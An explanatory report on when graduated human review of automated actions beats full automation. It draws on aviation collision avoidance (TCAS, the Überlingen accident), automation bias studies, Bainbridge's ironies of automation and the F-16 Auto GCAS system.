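# Graduated human review versus full automation: evidence from aviation, finance and industrial control, and what carries over to clinical care

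## What graduated human review is, and when it should beat full automation

Graduated human review is a way of running an automated system in which the degree of human involvement depends on the action. The system carries out some actions by itself, warns a person about others, and waits for a person before carrying out the rest. A tier is a class of actions that get the same degree of human involvement. Human review means a person checks an automated action and can change or stop it, before or after it takes effect. Under full automation, the system decides and acts with no person involved in the individual case.

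None of this is specific to AI. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a person used to do, which covers an autopilot or a pressure valve as well as a machine-learning model. Airliners, stock exchanges, banks, nuclear plants and hospitals all mix human review with full automation, and lawmakers tend to favour the human. More than forty US government policies require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions, according to *Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023). They take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide, but they object that regulators often respond to a weakness in an algorithm by simply adding a person, as if the result would combine the strengths of both. Whether it does depends on which errors the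 person can catch, how often they make a correct decision wrong, and how long they take.

### Tiers, and the moment of review

An office e-mail filter can use all four common tiers. It deletes messages from known spammers before anyone sees them (act alone). It moves likely advertising to a junk folder and sends the user a daily list of what it moved (act and report). It puts a banner across a message whose sender looks forged, and the user can click past it (warn). It holds a message with a suspicious attachment until someone in IT releases it (wait for approval).

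The banner is a soft block, a warning that the user can override. To override a system is to act against its warning, advice or action. Many filters also have a hard block, which the user cannot override. For example, program files never get through.

The timing of the review matters as much as the tier. A person can approve an action before it happens, supervise it while it happens, or audit it afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual terms: a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in at exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at overall performance. Approval is the safest in theory, since nothing happens until the person agrees, but it delays every action. Supervision causes no delay, but the supervisor has to notice a problem in time to intervene. An audit helps the case at hand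 only if someone can still undo the action.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use the example of hospital software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist can correct its output for a particular patient. A developer can watch results over many scans for a drop in accuracy and retrain the model, and a compliance officer can order retraining after reading patient reports. All three oversee the software, but only the radiologist can help the patient in the scanner now. If the hospital kept the developer and the compliance officer but dropped the radiologist, each diagnosis would be fully automated.

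### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale of human involvement comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. The table lists the scale's ten levels in the wording later sources usually use, with the nearest tier beside each.

| Level | Who does what | Nearest tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
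| 1 | The person does everything | None |
| 2–4 | The computer offers all the options, a short list, or one suggestion; the person decides and acts | Advice only |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | Wait for approval |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time | Between approval and supervision |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person | Act and report |
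| 8–9 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request (8) or only when its own rules call for it (9) | Close to acting alone |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without the person | Act alone |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks, because an inattentive person who does nothing stops the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

Warnings have no obvious place on this scale, because a system that warns may do much of the work and still take no action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. A smoke alarm automates the first two almost completely and leaves the other two to the people in the building,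 whereas a sprinkler automates all four. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes the human's work as well as taking some of it away, so they proposed judging a design first by its effects on the person (workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, loss of skill) and then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors.

### A rule for when review pays

Suppose a system is about to act and a person could check the action first. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong and L the loss if a wrong action goes through. Without review, the expected loss is p·L.

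A reviewer catches a share h of the wrong actions, which leaves p·(1−h)·L. The reviewer also wrongly reverses a share f of the right actions, at a loss of G each time, and every check costs c in working time and delay. So the expected loss with review is p·(1−h)·L + (1−p)·f·G + c. Review pays when that is less than p·L, which simplifies to:

p·h·L > (1−p)·f·G + c

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what the reviewer costs. Suppose p = 1%, L = $10,000, f = 2%, G = $500 and c = $20. The right side is then 0.99 × 0.02 × 500 + 20, or $29.90 per case, so review breaks even when the reviewer catches about 30% of the errors. A reviewer who catches 60% prevents $60 of loss per case, which makes review worthwhile, but full automation is better if the reviewer catches only 20% and prevents $20.

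Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing their misses and false alarms, weighted by the consequences of each and by how often failures occur. The simplest version of this comparison, in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), assumes a reviewer who never errs, so review is worthwhile whenever p exceeds c/L. In the example above, that threshold would be 0.2%. With the reviewer who catches 60%, it is about 0.5%, so if the system halved its error rate from 1%, review would barely be worthwhile, even if the reviewer performed as well as before.

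Even when reviewing every action loses money on average, reviewing the riskiest ones can save money. Suppose that a tenth of the actions contain nine tenths of the errors, and that the system can tell which tenth. The error rate there is 9%, and even the reviewer who catches only 20% of errors prevents $180 in losses per case at a cost of about $29. Among the remaining actions the error rate is about 0.1%, and review loses money with either reviewer. With the better reviewer, checking everything saves about $30 per action, averaged over all actions, while checking only the risky tenth saves about $51. This is the economic argument for tiers, and it depends on the system's ability to sort its own actions by risk. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports a related result, that sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more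 accurate than the model on those cases, regardless of the model's average accuracy.

The rule treats delay as a penalty, which works only when a late response still helps. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002), in *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation*, point out that the analysis of 2000 counted accuracy alone, and that Inagaki had made a similar comparison in 1999 for time-critical cases, such as an engine failure during take-off. The important quantity in such cases is the time budget, the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment at which action still helps. If a person cannot respond within it, h is zero however skilled they are. The rule also leaves out reasons for involving a person other than catching errors. Crootof and colleagues list several, including accountability and the dignity of the person affected by the decision.

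### Why most alerts for rare events are false

Many systems save the reviewer's time by raising an alert only when something looks wrong. If real problems are rare, most alerts will be false even when the detector is good.

When an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, a detector that catches 95% of events and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other cases will produce mostly false alarms. In 100,000 cases there are 100 events, and the detector finds 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms in the 99,900 ordinary cases, so only 95 of its 5,090 alerts are true, a little under 2%. Even if the detector caught every event, the share would still be about 2%. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

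These alerts could still be worth having. A case with an alert is almost twenty times as likely to contain the event as a case picked at random, and with the losses and costs of the earlier example, a reviewer who caught 60% of the events among the alerts would easily save more than the review costs. But keeping h at 60% is difficult when about 53 of every 54 alerts are false. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 98% of the time and catch no events. People also tire of alerts that are true but useless, so the broader term "nuisance alert" covers any alert that the recipient judges false, too early or unimportant.

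### Automation bias

Reviewers can also err through automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two forms: missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, and following a wrong instruction from the aid when other information contradicts it.

In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students did a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that told them when and how to respond, but it gave no prompt at six of the events and a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew the aid could fail and the gauges were always right. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events without prompts, while those without the aid missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.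 They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid.

Viewed as reviewers of the aid, these students responded correctly to between five and six of the 12 events at which it failed, an h of about 47%. But they also got about five of the other 88 wrong, sometimes perhaps by not responding at all. The gains and losses almost cancelled, leaving their score close to the 88 they would have got by always following the aid.

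In a second experiment, with 144 students, neither adding a second crew member nor printing the word "Verify" beside each instruction reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced how often they followed wrong instructions (2.59 of six, against 3.84 after ordinary training) but not how often they missed events. The result for the second crew member is more troubling, because organisations so often add a second person as a check. Two safeguards are independent when no single fault or shared mistake can defeat both, so two people relying on the same aid are not independent.

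Wrong automated suggestions can mislead experts as well as students. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

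### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants such as chemical works, traces the problem to the work that automation leaves for people. Designers automate what they know how to automate. The operator is left to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

Even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a process effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. The process therefore needs an alarm, and someone then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task". The computer was installed because it was faster than the operator and took more into account, so the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

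Taking over from automation is hard because skill fades without use and because a good decision depends on knowing what the plant has been doing. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no such preparation, and has to act when something unusual is wrong. In 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

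In the review rule, h tends to fall as the system improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to find and less practice at finding them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge supported automation in some cases, and recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Automatic shutdown requires a safe state, a condition in which waiting does little harm, such as a stopped reactor. An aircraft in the air has no safe state, so a person or a machine has to keep it stable. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought the plant should not be built. The paper is mostly reasoning from a small and mixed literature. In one of the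 studies it cites, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Applying the rule to a real system requires knowing p, h and f. Accident reports are useful for understanding how failures happen. Investigators can reconstruct what the system did, what the operator saw and how many seconds remained, and they can discover that one fault disabled two safeguards at once. But they investigate only after something has gone wrong. Their reports do not count the errors that reviewers caught, so they cannot be used to estimate h.

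Operational data supply the counts if someone records the right outcomes. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends logging four: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes on an unclear case. The first two give h and the third gives f. A count of overrides gives neither, because it does not separate good overrides from bad ones. Often nobody can separate them later either, since nobody can observe what would have happened if a stopped payment had gone through. Bainbridge noted that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish the data, because some types of error get reported more readily than others and people disagree about where an error began.

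Randomised experiments avoid this problem by assigning cases or people to review by chance, as researchers have done with loan decisions. Any systematic difference in outcomes is then the effect of the review. The weakness of these experiments is that errors can be unrealistically frequent. Skitka's aid failed at 12 events in 100, and in the mammogram study the suggestion was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases. Reviewers who meet an error every few minutes may behave differently from those who meet one a year. But if errors are made realistically rare, the experiment has to be much larger. To detect reliably that review halves a harm that occurs once in 1,000 cases, it needs roughly 47,000 cases with review and as many without. For disasters much rarer than that, accident reports are often the only direct evidence.

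## Airliner collision avoidance: computer advice flown by pilots

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) calculates how an aircraft should avoid another one, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre. In Sheridan and Verplank's terms it is close to level 4, where the computer suggests a single option, except that the rules now oblige pilots to accept it. Collisions between airliners are rare, but TCAS sends a radio message to the ground whenever it issues an instruction to manoeuvre, so researchers can compare over a thousand of these instructions with what the aircraft did next.

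### From first warning to manoeuvre

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS is the backup for when they fail. The US Congress required it after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. It relies on the transponder, a radio that answers radar signals with an aircraft's identity and altitude. The TCAS computer sends its own queries to nearby transponders, tracks each aircraft's distance, direction and altitude, and estimates how many seconds remain until it is closest.

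Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when 48 seconds remain, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the FAA's account of the Überlingen accident. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns amber. The pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they should not turn, climb or descend yet, because the display is too imprecise to steer by and the other crew would not know about the maneuver.

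When 35 seconds remain, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to change or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. The simplest are "climb, climb" and "descend, descend", each at 1,500 feet per minute. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS keeps monitoring the gap between the aircraft, and if it is not opening fast enough, TCAS can raise the instructed rate to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction.

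International standards give pilots five seconds to start responding, after which the aircraft should accelerate vertically at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. From level flight, it needs about three more seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, so roughly eight of the 35 seconds pass before the aircraft reaches the vertical speed TCAS advises. In the remaining 27 seconds it climbs or descends about 675 feet. Each further second of delay, such as time spent talking to a controller, reduces separation by 25 feet.

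### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner of Bashkirian Airlines, flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, on paths that crossed at right angles. Both had working TCAS. They collided over the German town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died. The FAA account includes a timeline from the flight recorders and radio recordings:

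| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the 757 to descend faster |
| 13 | The 757's crew reports "TCAS descend" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
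| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew received the controller's instruction to descend seven seconds before the TCAS advisory to climb, and by then they had already decided to descend. A copilot with no assigned duties on that flight objected that the TCAS advisory was to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot raised the point again five seconds before the collision.

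The 757's crew followed TCAS's instruction to descend, which made sense only if the Tupolev climbed. Two plans would probably have worked on their own: both crews following TCAS, or the Tupolev descending while the 757 stayed level. The Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by the time of the impact, so it would have passed beneath a 757 that had stayed level. The coordinated instructions protected the aircraft only if both crews followed them. When one crew did not, the other was put in danger by following its own instruction.

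The controller's screen did not show TCAS advisories, and when the 757's crew reported theirs, the controller was dealing with a late arrival at another workstation ten feet away. The controller had also told the Tupolev's crew that the 757 was to their right, at two o'clock, when it was approaching from the left.

The Swiss control centre had other safeguards, but they were not independent, and one night's maintenance disabled several of them. The visual display of its conflict alert and the main telephone system were both off. Someone had also misprogrammed the backup telephone system, so a German controller who saw the danger tried three times to call and could not get through. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, criticised the official German investigation for giving little guidance on how to assess such risks before maintenance begins. Johnson also found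 that the Swiss organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier near misses with similarities to the accident.

TCAS was independent of the control centre. A 1967 specification for collision avoidance systems had required this so that a failure on the ground could not disable the equipment in the air. But TCAS and the control centre both relied on the same pilots to act, and the pilots received contradictory instructions and had a few seconds to choose between them.

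### Why the advisory now takes precedence

The Tupolev's crew had followed their training. Their flight manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, which could be read to mean that the controller had final authority. DHL's manual followed American guidance and clearly required crews to obey the advisory. German investigators listed these contradictory rules among the causes of the accident, along with the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow it.

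A near-collision in Japan had exposed the same problem 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its TCAS then advised a climb, but the crew kept descending, while the other aircraft, a DC-10, descended on the advice of its own TCAS. The pilots could see each other and swerved at the last moment, seriously injuring nine people on the 747. Japan published its recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, a few weeks after Überlingen.

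On 1 October 2002 the German investigators asked ICAO to give resolution advisories priority over controllers' instructions. ICAO's procedures now require pilots to follow an advisory at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a crew reports that it is responding to an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

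The case for this order of precedence holds even if TCAS has no better judgment than a controller. An advisory appears only when the controller's separation has failed or seems about to. It takes account of which way TCAS has told the other aircraft to go, and it reaches the crew without waiting for a free radio channel. In terms of the review rule, checking with the controller adds delay when delay is most dangerous, and the controller has little chance of catching a TCAS error in the time available. The pilots keep a narrow power to override, which is useful because TCAS cannot detect the ground or an aircraft without a working transponder.

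### How often pilots follow the advice

A clear rule does not guarantee that crews follow it. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) provides the largest body of evidence on whether they do. The study, now cited in edition 2.2, was written for EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management. It examined 1,176 first advisories from 12 months of radar data, which covered more than nine million flight hours in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. It included only advisories lasting at least eight seconds, since shorter ones might not give a pilot time to respond.

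Individual pilots rarely receive advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, an article on the first edition, counted one for every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years, so most practice has to come from simulators.

The study scored the responses in two ways. Method A compared the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the speed the advisory required. Some experts objected that a descending aircraft cannot be climbing at full rate eight seconds later, however good its pilot. The study therefore added Method B, which calculates the vertical speed the aircraft could have reached if the pilot took five seconds to react and then accelerated as expected. It also allows 300 feet per minute for errors in the radar data.

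Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issues an advisory to level off. The pilot reacts after five seconds, then slows the climb at the expected rate of about 483 feet per minute every second. Three seconds later, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. Under Method B, this counts as following the advisory, because any climb rate up to about 950 feet per minute is acceptable at that moment. Method A can classify the same response as "opposite", because the aircraft is still climbing when it should be level.

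| Response after 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | No separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Opposite responses account for most of the disagreement between the two methods. Method B counts a response as opposite only if the pilot has changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction since the advisory began. Michalski and Drozdowski thought Method A probably overcounted these cases, and found that most of those they investigated involved pilots levelling off late. Twelve seconds after the advisory, the two methods nearly agree, with 55% following under Method A and 54% under Method B.

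Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents a higher figure, 58.7%, as the EUROCONTROL result. This matches the study's Method B figure for airline and cargo flights combined (468 of 798 advisories), which excludes business jets and military aircraft, whose crews did worse. The Method B figure for all operators is 55.0%.

Even by the generous method, nearly half of the responses did not match the expected TCAS response. Most of those were in the right direction but too weak, so 86% of crews moved the right way, whether or not strongly enough. Crews did worse on the most demanding advisories. Only 29% of crews told to climb and 34% of those told to descend were following properly after eight seconds, and about a quarter of each group had not responded at all. When TCAS strengthened or reversed its first instruction because it was not working, crews responded incorrectly more than half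 the time, though there were only about 30 such cases.

The study did not examine why crews responded as they did. One plausible reason for not following advisories is that many look needless from the cockpit. About 65% told the crew to level off, and these often arise when nothing has gone wrong. For example, when an aircraft climbs quickly towards an assigned altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft, TCAS predicts a collision because it does not take the planned level-off into account. A pilot who knows the assigned altitude may well see this as a nuisance alert. Yet crews followed level-off advisories more often than instructions to climb or descend, so annoyance at false alarms cannot be the whole explanation. Crews also failed to follow advisories at high altitude, so the common belief that pilots ignore them at low altitude because they can see the other aircraft cannot fully explain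 the failures either.

The radar data, like other counts of overrides, do not distinguish sensible overrides from dangerous ones. A pilot who disregards an advisory because the other aircraft is in plain view can produce the same radar track as a pilot who freezes.

The distances between the aircraft give a partial answer. Michalski and Drozdowski measured the vertical gap at the closest point in encounters where the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. With responses scored by Method A, the gap averaged 407 feet when crews followed an instruction to descend, 295 feet when their response was too weak and 60 feet when it was opposite. For instructions to climb, the averages were 643, 331 and 268 feet. One crew that did not climb as instructed passed within 24 feet of the other aircraft's altitude.

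These averages are in the expected direction, but they come from 38 encounters, and crews followed the advisory in only five. The sample includes only gaps below 1,000 feet, so it leaves out any encounter in which a good response opened a larger one. Following level-off advisories had no consistent benefit. In one group, crews with "opposite" responses had larger gaps than those who complied, apparently because they were late in levelling off at an altitude that was safe anyway. The data therefore support following instructions to climb or descend, but are too limited to estimate how much risk each failure adds.

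### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus has developed two ways to make the system less dependent on prompt manual flying. The first prevents needless advisories. If a traffic advisory sounds when an aircraft is close to its target altitude, the autopilot's guidance slows the climb or descent earlier than usual. TCAS then no longer predicts a collision, so it doesn't issue a resolution advisory. ICAO already recommends that pilots manually slow their climb or descent as they approach their target altitude, but the automatic version doesn't rely on them to remember.

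The second addition is an autopilot mode that flies the resolution advisory. A traffic advisory arms the mode, and a resolution advisory engages it. The autopilot then aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the range that TCAS permits. When the danger has passed, the aircraft heads back to its selected altitude. Pilots can disconnect the autopilot at any point and fly the manoeuvre themselves, with or without guidance on their displays.

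Under the standard procedure, pilots disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand, so a crew that hesitates and does nothing fails to avoid the other aircraft. The automatic mode, which is close to level 6 on the scale of automation, flies the manoeuvre even if the crew does nothing.

Crews seem willing to accept it. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350 and A380 aircraft and found that pilots left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. This is the manufacturer's own figure and covers only two types of large aircraft. Airbus gave no count of the advisories, but there would have been only about 160 if they were about as common as in the European data and the flights averaged eight hours. The percentage measures acceptance, not the separation achieved. When Airbus published the figure, in or shortly before 2022, only slightly more than 30% of its A320-family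 and A330 aircraft had the function switched on, although many of the others had all the equipment they needed.

### What automatic responses would gain

There are too few close encounters to show whether the automatic mode prevents collisions, so the best estimates come from simulation. SESAR JU's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 study for the European air traffic research programme, modelled encounters between aircraft with different kinds of response. It reported a risk ratio, which is the risk of a near mid-air collision with TCAS as a percentage of the risk without it.

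In the reference case, 20% of pilots ignored their advisories and the rest responded exactly as the standards expect. The risk ratio was 32.3, so TCAS removed about two thirds of the risk. The simulations then gave every TCAS aircraft an automatic response and varied the delay before it began. One set assumed that all advisories would now be followed. The other assumed that the pilots who ignored advisories before would go on doing so, perhaps by disconnecting the autopilot. With the standard acceleration of a quarter of gravity, the risk ratios were:

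| Delay before the autopilot responds | Same pilots still ignore advisories | All advisories followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | 30.3 | 11.6 |
| 4 seconds | 30.9 | 12.5 |
| 5 seconds | 33.0 | 15.5 |
| 7 seconds | 38.6 | 22.9 |

With a four-second delay and full compliance, the remaining risk falls by about 60%, from 32.3 to 12.5. If the same pilots still ignore their advisories, smoother or quicker flying by the others lowers it only to 30.9, so about nine tenths of the improvement comes from aircraft that would otherwise not have responded.

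The simulated autopilot took five seconds to respond to the first instruction and just as long to respond to follow-up instructions to climb faster or change direction. Pilots in the model who took five seconds over the first instruction followed the later ones sooner. A slow automatic response could therefore leave more risk than manual flying if some pilots still rejected it. SESAR JU recommended a delay of no more than four seconds.

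A fast autopilot response could also reduce the number of needless alerts. In another simulation, TCAS waited three seconds longer before issuing an advisory and the autopilot responded in two seconds. The remaining risk was still about 60% lower than in the reference case, and some aircraft that were about to level off safely received no advisory. But in one modelled encounter, the later advisory sent one aircraft across the other's altitude just as the other began to climb, and the gap shrank from 1,200 feet to 50.

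These results depend heavily on the assumption that a fifth of pilots do not respond. Under Method B, the later radar study found no response after eight seconds in 9% of all cases, but in about a quarter of instructions to climb or descend. If fewer crews ignore TCAS than the simulation assumed, automation would bring less benefit, although it would also correct the many weak responses that the reference case left out. Automation also cannot help an aircraft whose TCAS is off. Michalski and Drozdowski found that 1.4% of about 122,000 airline flights in a two-week sample flew for more than five minutes without a working system.

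This evidence strongly supports automating the response. Crews have little time to react, the manoeuvre is simple, and they often perform it late or weakly. Pilots can still disconnect the autopilot when they have a reason to.

### ACAS Xa and the problem of several automatic systems

The successor to TCAS, called ACAS Xa, improves the advice but still normally relies on pilots to fly it. Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. For ACAS Xa, they built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how long pilots take to respond, and assigned penalties to the outcomes: a very large one for a near-collision, and smaller ones for alerting a crew or changing an instruction. A computer then calculated the advisory with the lowest expected penalty for each situation in the model and stored the results in tables for use in flight. The method aims to reduce both collisions and needless alerts.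 It can allow for slow responses by pilots but cannot ensure that they respond.

The Air and Space Academy, a learned society based in Toulouse, has argued for automating the response, but warns about automatic systems that do not coordinate with each other. Coordination also matters when people are flying. At Überlingen, each crew followed a reasonable instruction, but the two instructions were incompatible. A similar conflict could arise inside one aircraft if TCAS issued an advisory to descend while an automatic ground-avoidance system commanded a climb. Pilots' procedures already give ground-proximity warnings priority over TCAS advisories, and designers of automatic responses would have to build the same priority into the controls.

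## Automatic pull-up in fighter jets and automatic nose-down in the Boeing 737 MAX

Airbus's autopilot mode flies a manoeuvre after TCAS has issued the instruction to the crew. Two other systems take over from a pilot who is flying by hand, without first getting the pilot's approval. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls F-16 fighters away from the ground and is credited with saving 13 pilots in the latest count. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners because of faulty sensor readings, and 346 people died in the crashes.

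### Why six warning systems did not help

Crashes in which the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The pilot may have lost track of which way is up, concentrated too long on a target, or blacked out in a hard turn. Amy Burns, who managed the Auto GCAS programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that F-16s had previously carried six warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour had not changed.

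False alarms were one reason. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, reported that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" the warnings or switched the systems off. Another reason was that a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented one may misunderstand it or pull the wrong way.

Even a perfectly accurate warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so better detectors would not have solved the problem. Engineers needed to know how early pilots would tolerate a warning.

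### The nuisance budget

Test pilots flew towards terrain in a range of conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They then rated how anxious they had been at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that pilots accepted an automatic recovery that began up to 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground. They considered anything earlier a nuisance, so this 1.5-second margin is the nuisance budget.

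However, even a pilot who knows what is happening needs at least two seconds to reliably begin a proper recovery. A warning early enough to react to therefore comes at least half a second earlier than pilots will accept. Niedober and colleagues concluded that nobody can design a ground warning free of nuisance alerts, and that the recovery had to be automatic.

A computer has almost no reaction time, so it can wait longer. Burns said that Auto GCAS acts when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain. The engineers used the 1.5-second budget to allow for errors in the terrain map, the aircraft's estimated position and the predicted path of the pull-up. With so little time left, asking the pilot for approval would be pointless, and h in the review rule would be zero.

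Earlier systems used height above the ground instead of time. At 450 knots, an aircraft loses about 200 feet in 1.5 seconds in a 10-degree dive and nearly 1,000 feet in a 60-degree dive, and the pull-up uses more height. A fixed height that leaves enough room in a steep dive would cause constant false alarms in low, level flight.

### Three rules, in order of priority

Auto GCAS carries a digital map of the terrain and uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on it. It repeatedly calculates the path a recovery would follow and compares it with the highest ground ahead. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot.

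Three rules governed the design, and Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, sets them out in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not impede. Pilots must remain free to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

The system's purpose ranks last because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and one that interfered with their missions would probably share the fate of the earlier warnings. The first rule also restricts when the system may act. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) states that it should manoeuvre only when this is reasonably certain not to make matters worse, and describes built-in checks to catch faults in the system itself.

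This order of priorities means accepting that some crashes will still happen. The design target was to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of ground collision seen in the past. That figure comes from design work and testing, not from use in service. In a test programme that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure.

The system warns the pilot before it takes over. Two chevrons (arrowheads) on the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight, move towards each other as the danger grows, and a warning sounds. The pilot can override the manoeuvre or add to it. The first pilot the system saved added to it by pulling 7 g instead of 5.

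### Trust, saves and riskier flying

Test pilots came to trust Auto GCAS mainly because of its lack of false alarms. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots from Edwards Air Force Base in California for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. The pilots also valued the system's reliability in tests, the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre, a wings-level pull at 5 g that they are trained to fly. Test pilots told Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, that the system did not act sooner than they would have. When researchers asked test pilots for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with in this system, 65% chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the person.

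Test pilots may have been easier to convince than other pilots because they had seen the system work many times. Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed ordinary F-16 pilots during the system's first years in service for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), and found that most of them also received it well. However, a pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep counted three unwanted pull-ups in 1,000 flying hours, and recalled many early complaints about the system interrupting strafing runs, in which a pilot dives to fire at a target on the ground.

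A 2016 rescue shows how little a human supervisor can do without access to the controls. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, flying nearby, saw the problem and repeatedly radioed the student to recover, but could not move the student's controls. The student was less than four seconds from death when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up.

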